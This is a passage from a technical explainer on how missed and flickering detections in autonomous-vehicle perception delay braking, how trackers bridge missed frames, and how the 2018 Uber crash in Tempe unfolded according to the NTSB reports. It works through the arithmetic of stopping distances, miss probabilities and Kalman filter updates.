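The evidence on collisions comes from simulation. In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) tested two simple controllers on a simulated car with lidar. An emergency controller braked when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and an adaptive cruise control kept at least 1.8 seconds behind the car in front. The six scenarios included highway following, stop-and-go traffic and another car cutting in. With normal perception, the brakes did not oscillate in any of the 720 runs (120 per scenario), and the paper reports no collisions in the four scenarios for which it gives a collision result.

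The researchers then introduced errors into the list of objects. When they made the car ahead disappear for more than 0.4 seconds in highway following, 27.3 per cent of runs ended in a collision. These collisions happened after the car had reappeared. The controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger, so braking began 0.6 seconds late on average. The lowest time to collision fell from 1.9 seconds to 0.7. In stop-and-go traffic there were fewer collisions, but the gap between the cars closed to less than a metre in 34.6 per cent of runs, compared with 2.3 per cent with normal perception.

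This controller starts to brake when a collision is 1.2 seconds away, so a delay of 0.6 seconds leaves only half of that time. If the obstacle is stationary and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared, a controller that starts on time can stop from any speed up to 14.4 metres per second. One that starts 0.6 seconds late can stop only from speeds up to 7.2 metres per second. The car in the 12-metre example would have 6 metres left when it began to brake and would hit the pedestrian at 5.3 metres per second, the same speed as with alternate detections.

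When detections alternated between consecutive frames, the brakes oscillated in 52.4 per cent of runs. Ganiuly and colleagues counted a run as oscillating if the car's acceleration repeatedly changed sign by more than 2 metres per second squared within 1.5 seconds. Average jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, was 2.7 times its normal value. Oscillation was most common in the cut-in scenario, where it occurred in 61.2 per cent of runs.

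A phantom obstacle also triggered emergency braking in 41.8 per cent of highway runs, and in almost three-quarters of those cases it lasted less than 0.3 seconds. None of these runs ended in a collision with another car, but in 38.7 per cent of them the time gap between cars fell below 1.2 seconds straight after the braking. When the system consistently overestimated the distance to an obstacle by 20 per cent, braking on the highway began half a second late on average. When it consistently underestimated distances in stop-and-go traffic, emergency braking became 46.2 per cent more frequent.

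Readers have good reason not to rely on the exact percentages. The paper is a preprint, does not name its simulator and has no scenario with a pedestrian. The researchers wrote the errors directly into the list of objects to imitate the effect of things that an attacker places by the road. They therefore chose the lengths and patterns of the gaps, which may differ from those caused by ordinary sensor noise.

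Some of the baseline figures are also hard to reconcile. The emergency controller is supposed to brake only when the time to collision falls below 1.2 seconds, and it braked in 6.1 per cent of the normal runs (about 44). Yet the lowest time to collision in any normal run was 1.6 seconds, so it should never have triggered. The paper reports peak deceleration in the normal runs as no more than 6 metres per second squared in one place, but elsewhere as above 6.5 in 4.8 per cent of those runs. It does not explain either discrepancy.

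The explanation of how the collisions happened is more convincing than the figure for how often they happened. A controller that loses an object and must start again will brake late in any simulator, and by the arithmetic above, a delay of this size has serious consequences. Simple safeguards in the controller reduced the failures considerably.

### Half a second in front of a stopped car

How long a gap must last to cause a crash depends on what the car does during it. In *The missing link*, Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) worked this out for one situation as part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. They aimed to connect a detector's error rate in single frames to the chance of a crash.

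In their example, an automated car is driving at 40 km/h, or 11.11 metres per second, towards a stopped car. Comfortable braking for this vehicle is 2.01 metres per second squared, and it cannot brake harder than 2.86, which is weak for a car. The plan is to brake comfortably and stop 4 metres short, so braking must begin

11.11² ÷ (2 × 2.01) + 4 ≈ 34.7 metres away.

If braking stops partway through, the vehicle has to brake harder afterwards to make up for it. The interruption becomes dangerous once even the hardest braking would not be enough. Using physics and simulation, Salay and colleagues found that in the worst case, an interruption of 0.48 seconds is long enough to be dangerous. In that case, the interruption begins 19.65 metres from a stopped car, and the automated vehicle accelerates at its maximum of 3.02 metres per second squared until braking resumes.

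The published figures are enough to retrace the calculation. After braking comfortably from 34.7 metres to 19.65 metres from the stopped car, the vehicle is travelling at about 7.9 metres per second. During the 0.48-second gap, it speeds up to 9.4 metres per second and covers 4.2 metres, leaving 15.5 metres to the car. At full braking it needs 15.4 metres to stop from that speed, so it would hit the car if the gap were any longer.

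By the same arithmetic, an interruption that begins anywhere between 27 and 10 metres from the stopped car becomes dangerous after about half a second. The vehicle's behaviour during the interruption matters far more than where it begins. If the vehicle coasted at 7.9 metres per second instead of accelerating, it would need 11 metres to stop once braking resumed, so it could coast for 8.6 of the 19.65 metres, or about 1.1 seconds. A car that could brake at 7 metres per second squared would also have about 1.1 seconds, even if it accelerated throughout the interruption.

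### From seconds to missed frames

At ten frames a second, 0.48 seconds is about five frames. The vehicle keeps braking after the first miss because its tracker coasts, using prediction to keep the stopped car on its list until the detector has missed it nine times in a row. Salay and colleagues therefore count 5 + 9 = 14 misses before an interruption can be dangerous. Assuming nine frames of coasting would be generous for a pedestrian, because *Beyond Leaderboard Scores* (Wojcikiewicz and Paez-Granados, 2026) found that after one second without detections, no tracker that used only detections still had a correct track in more than half of cases.

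The next step is the chance of 14 misses in one approach. Braking comfortably from 11.11 metres per second takes about 5.5 seconds, or 55 frames. If the detector misses the stopped car in each frame with probability p, and the frames are independent, the chance of at least 14 misses is the sum, for every number l from 14 to 55, of

C(55, l) × pˡ × (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ˡ,

where C(55, l) is the number of ways to choose which l frames are the misses. This is the binomial distribution, which also gives the chance of at least 14 heads in 55 tosses of a biased coin.

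The value of p comes from tests of PointPillars, a widely used lidar detector, on recordings from a German city. In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the car ahead in 5.2 per cent of 1,479 frames. Raising this to 6.7 per cent allows for sampling error, and the formula then gives 1.15 × 10⁻⁵, or about one approach in 87,000.

The bound for crowded scenes, with more than ten objects within 40 metres, was much worse, at 2.06 × 10⁻³, or one approach in 485. The detector missed 4.5 per cent of frames in these scenes, a slightly lower rate than in uncrowded ones, but there were only 67 frames to test, so the allowance for sampling error raised the figure to 11 per cent. Crowded scenes make up less than 5 per cent of driving in the recordings but account for almost 90 per cent of the combined bound of about one approach in 10,000. More test frames might reduce the combined bound considerably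 without any change to the detector.

The safety case assumes a stopped car at every intersection, or one every 500 metres. At 40 km/h that makes 80 approaches an hour, so a bound of one crash in 10,000 approaches permits a crash about every 125 hours. This figure is deliberately pessimistic, because it assumes a stopped car at every intersection and counts any 14 misses as a crash. Many patterns with that many misses would be harmless, such as two separate runs of nine, which the tracker would bridge.

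The assumption that frames are independent is optimistic, and it could outweigh that caution. Salay and colleagues consider it appropriate for typical cars but concede that a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in a thousand is of a kind the detector never finds, the average miss rate rises by only a tenth of a percentage point, which the test would barely detect. But the chance of a crash becomes at least one in a thousand, ten times the combined bound.

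### The length of a gap and the number of misses

Piazzoni and colleagues separated the two effects in an experiment. They ran Apollo 3.5, Baidu's open-source driving system, in a driving simulator and replaced its perception with the true list of objects, with errors added by a model. In one set of tests, the automated car came up behind a vehicle travelling at an average of 7, 10 or 15 metres per second and followed it to a red light. The model made the vehicle ahead vanish from the list at random times. The researchers varied how much of the time the vehicle was visible and how long it typically stayed visible or missing, from a fraction of a second up to 10 seconds. They ran each combination at least 30 times.

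The share of runs without a collision rose as the vehicle was visible for more of the time, but only up to about 75 per cent visibility. The length of the longest gap had a much stronger effect. Apollo could avoid a collision even when the vehicle was invisible for much of the time, as long as each gap was short enough.

The error model, like the earlier calculation with the correlation r, was a two-state Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss in the next frame depends only on whether the current frame is a miss. If q is the chance that a miss is followed by another, a gap lasts 1 ÷ (1 − q) frames on average, and a gap that has begun lasts at least n frames with probability qⁿ⁻¹. If frames are independent, q is the overall miss rate.

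Suppose two detectors each miss a pedestrian in 10 per cent of frames. The first detector's misses are independent, so a gap that has begun lasts five frames or more with probability 0.1⁴, or 0.0001. In the second, each miss is followed by another with probability 0.8, so the probability of a gap that long is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41. The second detector starts fewer gaps because its misses are clustered, but it still has far more gaps of five frames or more. The table shows the effect at ten frames a second, with the miss rate held at 10 per cent.

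| Chance that a miss repeats | Average gap | Chance that a gap lasts 0.5 s or more | Average time between such gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (independent) | 0.11 s | 0.0001 | 3 hours |
| 0.5 | 0.2 s | 0.06 | 32 s |
| 0.8 | 0.5 s | 0.41 | 12 s |
| 0.9 | 1.0 s | 0.66 | 15 s |

The last column wrongly assumes that the pedestrian stays ahead of the car the whole time, but the comparison still holds. A half-second gap is rare when misses are independent, but likely to occur in many ordinary encounters when misses are persistent. In the bottom row, such gaps become slightly less frequent again but last longer.

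The same model can be applied to the stopped car. If the miss rate stays at 6.7 per cent but each miss repeats with probability 0.8, the chance that an approach of 55 frames contains 14 misses in a row is about 3 per cent, almost 3,000 times the bound for uncrowded scenes. With a repeat probability of 0.5, it is still about 15 times the bound. Both figures count only unbroken runs, whereas the bound is supposed to cover 14 misses in any arrangement.

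Salay and colleagues did not measure how often a miss repeated, but a test of the same detector, PointPillars, on other recordings provides a little evidence. *MTBF Model for AVs* reports that 25,200 lidar frames, or 1.4 hours of driving, contained three runs of missed frames that could have led to a serious crash if the vehicle ahead had been standing still. The runs totaled 17 frames and averaged 5.7, which is more than a second at the recordings' rate of five frames a second. In the Markov model, that average corresponds to a repeat probability of about 0.82. Three runs are far too few to settle the number, but 17 independent misses among 25,200 frames would be very unlikely to fall into only three runs.

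That paper nevertheless treats every frame as a new situation when it calculates a crash rate, and it acknowledges that this ignores how long each miss lasts. The later *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) includes duration by modeling an overlooked hazard as lasting for a random time, after which the vehicle either detects it late or has an accident. For fast driving away from intersections, it sets the average time at 0.8 seconds, longer than the 0.48 seconds in the stopped-car case.

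However, short gaps can be unsafe. In another test, Piazzoni and colleagues had a pedestrian cross in front of the automated car. The detector found her in every frame, but the system lost track of her with a set probability each time and then treated her as a new obstacle. Safety declined as this probability rose. When it approached one half, Apollo could no longer estimate her speed, did not predict that she would walk into its path, and did not brake.

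A vehicle directly ahead is in the way whether or not the software has a record of its movement, so each new detection is enough to restart braking. A pedestrian still at the side of the road is a danger only because of where she is going, which a single frame does not show. An interruption that erases the record of her movement can therefore do harm even if it lasts no time at all.

Both findings come from a single driving system, Apollo, which was not very capable. In a further test with a pedestrian standing in the middle of the road, it failed even with perfect perception, which the researchers attributed to a weakness in its decision-making. The model of missed detections is also simple. *PEM* (2023), a paper on perception error models for virtual testing, lists distance, the object's properties and obstructions as influences on errors, in addition to changes over time. A chain with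 fixed probabilities ignores the first three. It also gives a gap the same chance of ending in every frame, however long it has lasted, whereas a pedestrian hidden by a parked van reappears when she has walked past it.

Many trackers, as well as safety calculations, assume that frames are independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) gives an example from recorded driving in which a lidar detector lost a car for three frames, probably because the car was far away and black. Suppose a tracker assigns a probability of 99.9 per cent to the car's existence and assumes that the detector will miss an existing car in 5 per cent of frames. If the tracker treats misses as independent, the probability of missing the car three times in a row is 1 in 8,000, and after three misses the probability that the car exists falls to 11 per cent. Motro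 and Ghosh's tracker allows for the car becoming temporarily undetectable, so the same three misses reduce the probability only to 87.5 per cent.

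## How does tracking bridge missed frames?

A tracker supplies the memory that a controller lacks when it reacts only to the latest frame.

### The tracking cycle

*Immortal Tracker* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes the cycle that most trackers of this kind follow. In each new frame, the tracker first predicts where every tracked object should be. It then pairs the predicted boxes with the detector's boxes using the Hungarian algorithm, a standard method that finds the set of pairs with the best total score. When a detected box matches a track, the tracker uses it to correct the track's position and speed. Unmatched boxes start new tracks. If a track has no matching box, the tracker keeps its predicted position until the next frame.

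A new track is tentative, because the box that started it may be a ghost. The tracker in *Multi-object Detection, Tracking and Prediction in Rugged Dynamic Environments* (2023) confirms a track after detections in three consecutive frames and deletes it after five consecutive misses. The tracker in *Event-RGB Adaptive Tracking for Nighttime Highway Perception* (2026) confirms a track only once it is half a second old and has five matches, and it outputs only confirmed tracks. It lets a confirmed track coast for up to 0.5 seconds but a tentative one for only 0.2 seconds, so that ghosts disappear quickly.

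Whether a pedestrian gets her old track back after a gap depends on how strict the matching is. In tests on the Waymo Open Dataset, a large collection of recorded drives, Immortal Tracker rejected a pair of boxes if the volume they shared was less than a tenth of the volume they covered together. For a pedestrian half a metre wide, the prediction can then be wrong by only about 0.4 metres sideways. Pang, Li and Wang (2021), in *SimpleTrack*, use a measure that also works for boxes that do not touch:

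GIoU = I ÷ U − (C − U) ÷ C,

where I is the volume that the boxes share, U is the volume they cover together, and C is the volume of the smallest convex shape that encloses both. They accept pairs that score above −0.5, which allows the same pedestrian to be almost 1.5 metres from her predicted position. The looser limit also makes it easier to match her by mistake to someone walking beside her.

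### Predicting through three missed frames

Most of these trackers predict with a Kalman filter, which stores an estimate together with a measure of its uncertainty. In the simplest version, the filter estimates only the pedestrian's position x across the road and takes her speed v as known. The prediction step is

x ← x + v × Δt, P ← P + Q,

where Δt is the time between frames and P is the variance of the position, which is its standard deviation squared. Q is the variance that each frame adds because she may not move exactly as predicted. When the detector reports a position z, the update step is

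K = P ÷ (P + R), x ← x + K(z − x), P ← (1 − K)P,

where R is the variance of the detector's own position error. K lies between 0 and 1 and sets how far the estimate moves towards the new detection.

Suppose a pedestrian is 2 metres from the kerb and walking at 1.4 metres per second, and the detector processes ten frames a second. The detector's position error has a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, so the measurement variance R is 0.04. The process noise variance Q is 0.01. After a long run of detections, the variance of the position estimate, P, settles at about 0.016, a standard deviation of 0.13 metres. The detector then misses her in the next three frames.

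| Frame | Detected position | Estimated position | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 m | 2.00 m | 0.13 m |
| 1 | none | 2.14 m | 0.16 m |
| 2 | none | 2.28 m | 0.19 m |
| 3 | none | 2.42 m | 0.21 m |
| 4 | 2.46 m | 2.50 m | 0.15 m |

In the fourth frame, the filter predicts 2.56 metres with a standard deviation of 0.24, and the detector finds her at 2.46. K is now 0.58, compared with 0.39 without a gap. Because the prediction is less certain, the filter gives the detection more weight and moves the estimate to 2.50 metres.

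A full filter also estimates speed. P then becomes a matrix, a grid of numbers that holds the uncertainty in each quantity and the links between them. The prediction step becomes P ← FPFᵀ + Q, where the matrix F moves each position by speed times Δt. Taherin and colleagues use ten quantities for each box in Albireo: the position of its centre, its width and height, the rate at which each of these changes, and the acceleration of the centre. An error of 0.3 metres per second in the pedestrian's speed shifts her predicted position by 0.09 metres after three missed frames and by 0.3 metres after ten. *Integrated Gaussian Processes for Robust and Adaptive Multi-Object Tracking* (2025) describes a tracker that deletes a track after too many misses or when the variance of its position becomes too high. If the example included that speed error, a limit of half a metre on the standard deviation would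 end the track at the twelfth miss.

The filter's uncertainty reflects its assumptions about how people move, and a particular pedestrian may move differently. If she stops abruptly as the gap begins, the predicted position keeps moving. After three misses it is wrong by 0.42 metres, twice the standard deviation in the table. After ten misses it is wrong by 1.4 metres, four times the standard deviation the simple filter would then give. Taherin and colleagues note that with a fixed Q, uncertainty grows as fast for a stationary object as for a moving one, and may grow too slowly for a fast one. They say their predictions can drift, for example, when a pedestrian abruptly moves sideways at a crosswalk.

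### The cost of deleting a track

When a tracker deletes an object too early and later finds it again, it starts a second track for the same object, which counts as an identity switch. Pang and his co-authors found that early deletion caused 91 per cent of identity switches for pedestrians in the Waymo recordings, and matching to the wrong object caused the rest. For vehicles, Wang, Chen and colleagues traced 2,890 of another tracker's 2,891 switches to early deletion.

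After deleting a track, a tracker that needs three detections in a row to confirm a new one leaves the pedestrian out of its output for at least two more frames once the detector recovers. The wait is usually longer if detections flicker. With the 31 per cent miss rate from the earlier example, and misses that are independent from frame to frame, getting three in a row takes 6.6 frames on average, in which a car at 50 km/h covers about 9 metres. *ModTrack* (2026) lowers the count by one after a miss instead of resetting it to zero. For a rule that requires five hits, this would cut the same pedestrian's average wait from about 17 frames to 11, provided that the tracker keeps the tentative track alive.

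The new track also has no speed estimate. If each detected position has an error of 0.2 metres, two detections a tenth of a second apart give a speed with a standard deviation of 2.8 metres per second, twice her walking pace. Fitting a line through five detections reduces that to 0.6, and through ten to 0.2. The tracker may therefore need another half-second or more to determine whether she is walking into the road. For this reason, Apollo ignored a crossing pedestrian whom it detected in every frame but kept treating as new.

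A tracker can avoid deleting tracks too early by using the weak detections that the confidence threshold normally removes. Pang and his co-authors give an example in which an object scores 0.8, 0.6, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.8 in successive frames. With a threshold of 0.5, the tracker finds no match in the third and fourth frames, deletes the track and starts another in the fifth. In their version, a box that scores above 0.1 keeps an existing track alive if it agrees with the predicted position. The tracker does not use this box to correct its estimate, because weak boxes tend to be badly placed. This method reduced the rate of pedestrian identity switches from 0.96 to 0.42 per cent. It would help the pedestrian whose score dipped to 0.48, but not one whose score fell almost to zero.

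Immortal Tracker never deletes a track. Compared with a version that deleted tracks after two frames without a match, it reduced pedestrian identity switches from 0.94 to 0.26 per cent. The share of pedestrians missing from its output hardly changed, from 30.6 to 30.5 per cent, because it reports only tracks that match a detection in the current frame. This keeps stale predictions from counting as false positives. A controller that used this output would still lose the pedestrian in every gap, although her speed history would be intact when she was detected again. To bridge these gaps, the tracker must also report predicted boxes for unmatched tracks.

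### How long a track should coast

When the detector misses a confirmed object whose last real match had a confidence of at least 0.5, Albireo reports its predicted box for up to two missed frames in a row. A new match resets the count. The test recordings had five frames a second, so the limit was 0.4 seconds. Taherin and colleagues also tried limits of five and eight frames, which lowered accuracy because outdated boxes persisted. They advise treating the limit as a short length of time rather than a number of frames. At ten frames a second, two frames would cover only 0.2 seconds.

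On 200 dashcam clips, Albireo had an average precision of 0.617 with this rule, while three versions without it scored between 0.572 and 0.578. Those versions also ran the detector less often, so the rule may not account for the whole difference. Running the same detector on every frame, with no tracker, gave 0.609. Part of the rule's benefit is therefore to recover accuracy that the energy-saving system itself loses by skipping frames and deleting objects. With two other detectors, the complete system was 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points less accurate than the detector alone. When scoring required a closer fit between predicted and true boxes, accuracy fell by about 4 to 5 points with all three detectors.

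With the main detector, the rule filled in at least one missing object in 61 per cent of the frames on which the detector ran. The results pool seven classes of object, so they do not show how well the rule works for pedestrians, and the researchers offer no safety guarantee.

Other trackers bridge much longer gaps. The safety case for the stopped car assumed nine frames, but the tracker in *Deep Learning-Based Robust Multi-Object Tracking via Fusion of mmWave Radar and Camera* (2024) deletes a track only after 20 misses in a row, or two seconds at ten frames a second. If such a tracker confirmed a ghost in the car's path and the controller braked at 6 metres per second squared for those two seconds, the car would slow by 12 metres per second, enough to stop it from 43 km/h. The tracker also deletes objects whose visibility score, a measure of how consistently the sensor has detected them,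 falls below 60 per cent. If that score is the share of frames with a detection, the rule would delete a pedestrian detected in every other frame, even though the sensor never misses them twice in a row.

Long coasting can also endanger a real pedestrian. Suppose one stops in the middle of a 3.5-metre-wide lane just as the detector loses her. Her predicted position keeps moving at 1.4 metres per second and leaves the lane after 1.25 seconds. The tracker still has a track for her, but the controller treats the lane as clear. Allowing for uncertainty in her position would prevent this only if Q were large enough to cover a sudden stop, but a large Q makes every coasting track occupy more of the road.

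### Existence probability

Counting misses is the most common way to decide when to delete a track, according to *Multi-Object Tracking based on Imaging Radar 3D Object Detection* (2024). A count gives every miss the same weight, however often the detector misses such objects. The alternative is to store the probability that the object exists and update it in every frame. *Extended Existence Probability Using Digital Maps for Object Verification* (2020) describes a system that stores this probability for each track, along with the object's position and the probability of its class.

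The revision follows Bayes' rule. Let r be the probability that the pedestrian exists, D the chance that the detector reports her in a frame if she does, and F the chance that it reports something there if she does not. After a miss,

r ← r(1 − D) ÷ [r(1 − D) + (1 − r)(1 − F)],

and after a detection,

r ← rD ÷ [rD + (1 − r)F].

For the pedestrian whom the detector misses in 31 per cent of frames, D is 0.69. If F is 0.05 and r starts at 95 per cent, one miss lowers r to 86 per cent, a second to 67 and a third to 40. A single detection then raises it to 90. If the detector instead kept missing the pedestrian, r would fall below 1 per cent at the seventh miss, or at the 11th if a longer run of detections had first raised r to 99.9 per cent. A well-established track therefore survives more misses, and the controller can use one threshold of r for braking and a much lower one for deleting the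 track.

The result depends heavily on D. If the tracker wrongly assumed a detection rate of 95 per cent for the same pedestrian, the first miss alone would halve her probability of existing, from 95 per cent to about 50. D must therefore be lower for pedestrians who are far away, partly hidden or in the dark. The formula also treats each miss as independent evidence, so it lowers r too much when one cause produces several misses in a row, as Motro and Ghosh showed with the black car. A full version also lowers r slightly in every frame to allow for the pedestrian leaving the area.

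### Detectors with their own memory

A tracker receives only the boxes that the detector produces. Some newer detectors use earlier frames themselves, so they can combine faint evidence from several readings before the software applies a threshold. The simplest method is to merge several lidar readings into one input. Wang and colleagues, who designed the stability index, found that using four readings instead of one raised pedestrian stability from 68.4 to 71.7 with one detector and from 70.2 to 75.3 with another. Accuracy improved by more than 5 points with both detectors, but the method required much more computation.

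*Deflickering Vision-Based Occupancy Networks through Lightweight Spatio-Temporal Correlation* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents OccLinker, an add-on that reduces flicker in occupancy networks. These networks divide the space around a vehicle into small cells and predict what fills each one. OccLinker compares the current camera images with stored features from earlier frames and with the changes between images, then corrects the network's output. In one recorded scene, roadside plants partly hid a pedestrian walking along the pavement. A network without memory missed her in two of five frames, and an existing network with memory missed her in one. With OccLinker added, the network without memory detected her in all five.

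That scene is an illustration, and the average gains are small. The researchers measured the share of cells around moving objects that kept the same label from one frame to the next. OccLinker raised this share from 58.3 to 60.6 per cent with one network and from 67.3 to 70.1 per cent with another. With the first network, accuracy on moving objects fell slightly, from 18.4 to 18.3. The recordings have only two labelled frames a second, so the measure is weak evidence about flicker between frames a tenth of a second apart. Even a perfect network would score below 100 per cent, because cells should change label as a pedestrian walks through them.

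Using more earlier frames did not always help. Consistency was best with two and fell with a third, while accuracy was best with one. The researchers also tried a simple running average that gave each new frame a weight of 15 per cent. Consistency rose to 89 per cent, but overall accuracy dropped from 20.3 to 11.8. With that weight, something that has just appeared needs five frames, or about two seconds in these recordings, to make up half of the average. The system would be slow to register a pedestrian stepping into the road, even though its output looked steady.

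Memory can make detection worse if it stores poor evidence. *RCT-AD* (2026) tested a driving model that screens out unreliable sensor features before storing them. On a measure that combines several kinds of detection accuracy, the model scored 52.0 with screening but no memory, 48.1 with memory but no screening, and 55.6 with both.

Much of the other recent work assumes that memory improves stability but does not measure flicker. *DREAM* (2026), for example, stores compressed descriptions of past lidar scans and retrieves the most similar ones to steady predictions for distant or rarely seen objects. *Ultralytics YOLO Evolution* (2025), a review of a widely used family of camera detectors, notes that most tests still use single images and lists memory between frames as a direction for future work.

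### What tracking cannot repair

Coasting protects only objects that the tracker has already confirmed. If confirmation takes three detections in a row, a pedestrian detected only in alternate frames is never confirmed, however long she stays in view. Someone who has just stepped out from behind a van has no track at all. Memory can also make new pedestrians harder to detect. Some lidar systems use past detections to choose where to scan most densely, and *CARE* (2026) found that they under-sample objects they have not detected before. To correct this, it reserves some scanning for camera detections that do not match anything in memory.

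A short coasting limit also fails to cover long gaps. In the earlier example with a correlation of 0.8 between frames, 55 per cent of gaps would outlast a limit of 0.4 seconds, and 26 per cent would outlast one of 0.9 seconds. If the frames were independent, fewer than 1 per cent would outlast even the shorter limit. The vehicle could slow down or coast its tracks for longer when its detector is failing, but such failures are hard to recognise. Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, built a monitor that checks the internal signals of a lidar detector for signs of missed objects. When they set it to catch 95 per cent of failures, it also raised an alarm in 76 per cent of cases without a failure. Using a short sequence of frames instead of a single frame had reduced this false-alarm rate only from 82 to 76 per cent.

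A longer coasting time does not help if the software starts a new track whenever the class label changes, because the new track keeps nothing from the old one. In Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, an automated test vehicle's software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions each time it changed her classification.

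## What went wrong when a test vehicle kept reclassifying a pedestrian?

On the night of 18 March 2018, an automated test vehicle struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The vehicle was a Volvo XC90 running a driving system that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was developing, with an employee in the driver's seat to supervise it. The fullest account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates transport accidents without assigning blame. Uber supplied the driving system's data. Investigators could check the car's movements against Volvo's separate recorders but had no second source for how the software had labelled Herzberg.

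The road was dry and had street lighting. The car was in the right-hand of two through lanes at about 44 mph (20 metres per second). Herzberg came from the left, away from any crosswalk. The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The published timeline shows that the system tracked her without a gap until the car hit her, but it kept changing her label. Each entry in the table holds until the next one, and the distances are calculated from the recorded speeds.

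| Time before impact | Distance left | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | 110 m | vehicle (from radar) | none |
| 5.2 s | 102 m | other (from lidar) | stationary |
| 4.2 s | 82 m | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 s | 76 m | vehicle | along the left lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | 74 to 52 m | alternates between vehicle and other | alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 s | 50 m | bicycle | stationary |
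| 2.5 s | 48 m | bicycle | along the left lane |
| 1.5 s | 28 m | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 s | 22 m | bicycle | in the car's lane |

The car slowed from about 45 to 39 mph before the impact, but only because it was preparing to turn right at the next junction.

The investigators do not explain why the label was so unstable. Distance may be part of the reason. The lidar had a range of a little over 100 metres, so it first detected Herzberg near the limit of its range, where a pedestrian returns few points. The bicycle at her side would also have given her an unusual outline.

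### How a new label erased her movement

The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes how the software predicted an object's path. The software combined the object's earlier positions with a goal that depended on its label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally had the goal of travelling along that lane. An object labelled "other" had no goal, and the software treated it as stationary. Whenever the label changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started again from the current one.

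The lane widths suggest that Herzberg was walking at roughly 1.6 metres per second. From 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before the impact, while the software alternated between labelling her "vehicle" and "other", she moved almost 2 metres closer to the car's lane. After each change, the software predicted that she would stay where she was. When a label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the left lane. Both predictions placed her outside the car's path, so neither called for braking.

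If the software had kept her positions from the first detection, then 2.7 seconds before the impact it would have had a record of almost three seconds of steady movement across the road. Extending that movement at the same speed would have put her in the car's lane about a second and a half later, before the car reached her. Apollo failed in much the same way in the simulated crossing by Piazzoni and colleagues.

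The lost history explains only part of the failure, because the software also mispredicted Herzberg's path while its label was steady but wrong. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before the impact, the label stayed at "bicycle". She moved about another 1.7 metres sideways in that time, and the software could use those positions, but it still predicted that she would travel along the left lane. The goal attached to the label seems to have outweighed her movement.

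Even if the software had correctly labeled her a pedestrian, it might not have predicted that she would cross. Away from a crosswalk, it could predict a crossing only from a pedestrian's measured speed, and only while it continued to label her a pedestrian. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*, published before the final report, described the system as unable to classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. According to the final report, the system could identify pedestrians elsewhere but did not assign them the goal of crossing.

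At 1.5 seconds before impact, the label changed back to "other", and the software again treated Herzberg as stationary. She was now partly in the car's lane, so the software planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Within 0.3 seconds that plan was no longer possible.

### The room that was left to stop

Uber limited the system's braking to 7 metres per second squared. It also limited how fast the braking could build up, to a jerk of 5 metres per second cubed. At that rate, the car needed 7 ÷ 5 = 1.4 seconds to reach the hardest braking allowed.

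At 2.7 seconds before the impact, the car was travelling at 20 metres per second. If it had started to brake then, in the first 1.4 seconds it would have covered

20 × 1.4 − (5 × 1.4³) ÷ 6 ≈ 25.7 metres

and slowed to 15.1 metres per second. From that speed it needed another

15.1² ÷ (2 × 7) ≈ 16.3 metres,

which makes 42 metres in all. About 52 metres remained. The car could therefore have stopped 10 metres short of Herzberg without exceeding its own limits, provided that it began to brake at once.

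The car could have stopped within its braking limits until about 2.2 seconds before the impact. When the software first predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, the car needed about 40 metres to stop within those limits and had 22. The wrong predictions had delayed braking until a normal stop was no longer possible, before any emergency rule applied.

### One second without braking

The software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision would take harder or more abrupt braking than the limits allowed. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding back any braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path.

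Uber told investigators it was worried that false alarms could make the car carry out extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Its test vehicles had been in 37 earlier crashes and incidents while driving themselves, and in 25 of these another vehicle hit the test vehicle from behind. The NTSB does not say whether unnecessary braking caused any of them. It accepted that a brief suppression can be technically reasonable in a system still under development, but concluded that Uber's overall design for emergencies had increased the risk.

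If the software could still avoid the collision within the limits once the second was over, it braked as hard as they allowed. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. It never braked hard just to make an impact less severe.

This combination left almost no role for emergency braking. Suppression began only when the car could no longer stop within the limits, and a second later the car would be even closer to the hazard. The software could then brake hard only if the hazard had moved or the software had revised its estimate of the danger. It would not brake hard for a pedestrian who remained in the car's path.

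In Tempe, the car travelled about 19 of the remaining 22 metres during the suppression, which ended 0.2 seconds before impact. The alarm sounded, but the data do not show whether the gradual slowing had begun before the operator took the steering wheel. The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The next table gives estimates of what would have happened if the car had started braking at 1.2 seconds, when it was travelling at 43 mph and had 22 metres left. The first row is the recorded result, and the others are calculated.

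| Response | Speed at impact |
|---|---|
| One second of suppression, as happened | 39 mph |
| Immediate braking within the limits of 7 m/s² and 5 m/s³ | 35 mph |
| Immediate braking with the jerk limit raised to 20 m/s³ | 23 mph |
| Full braking at about 9 m/s² from the first instant | stops about 1.5 m short |

Police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 metres per second squared on that road. The last row ignores the delay in real brakes, and a delay of even a tenth of a second would eliminate the margin. Still, the jerk limit appears to have mattered at least as much as the suppression, because under the original limit, braking a second earlier would have reduced the impact speed by only about 4 mph.

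### The operator and the company

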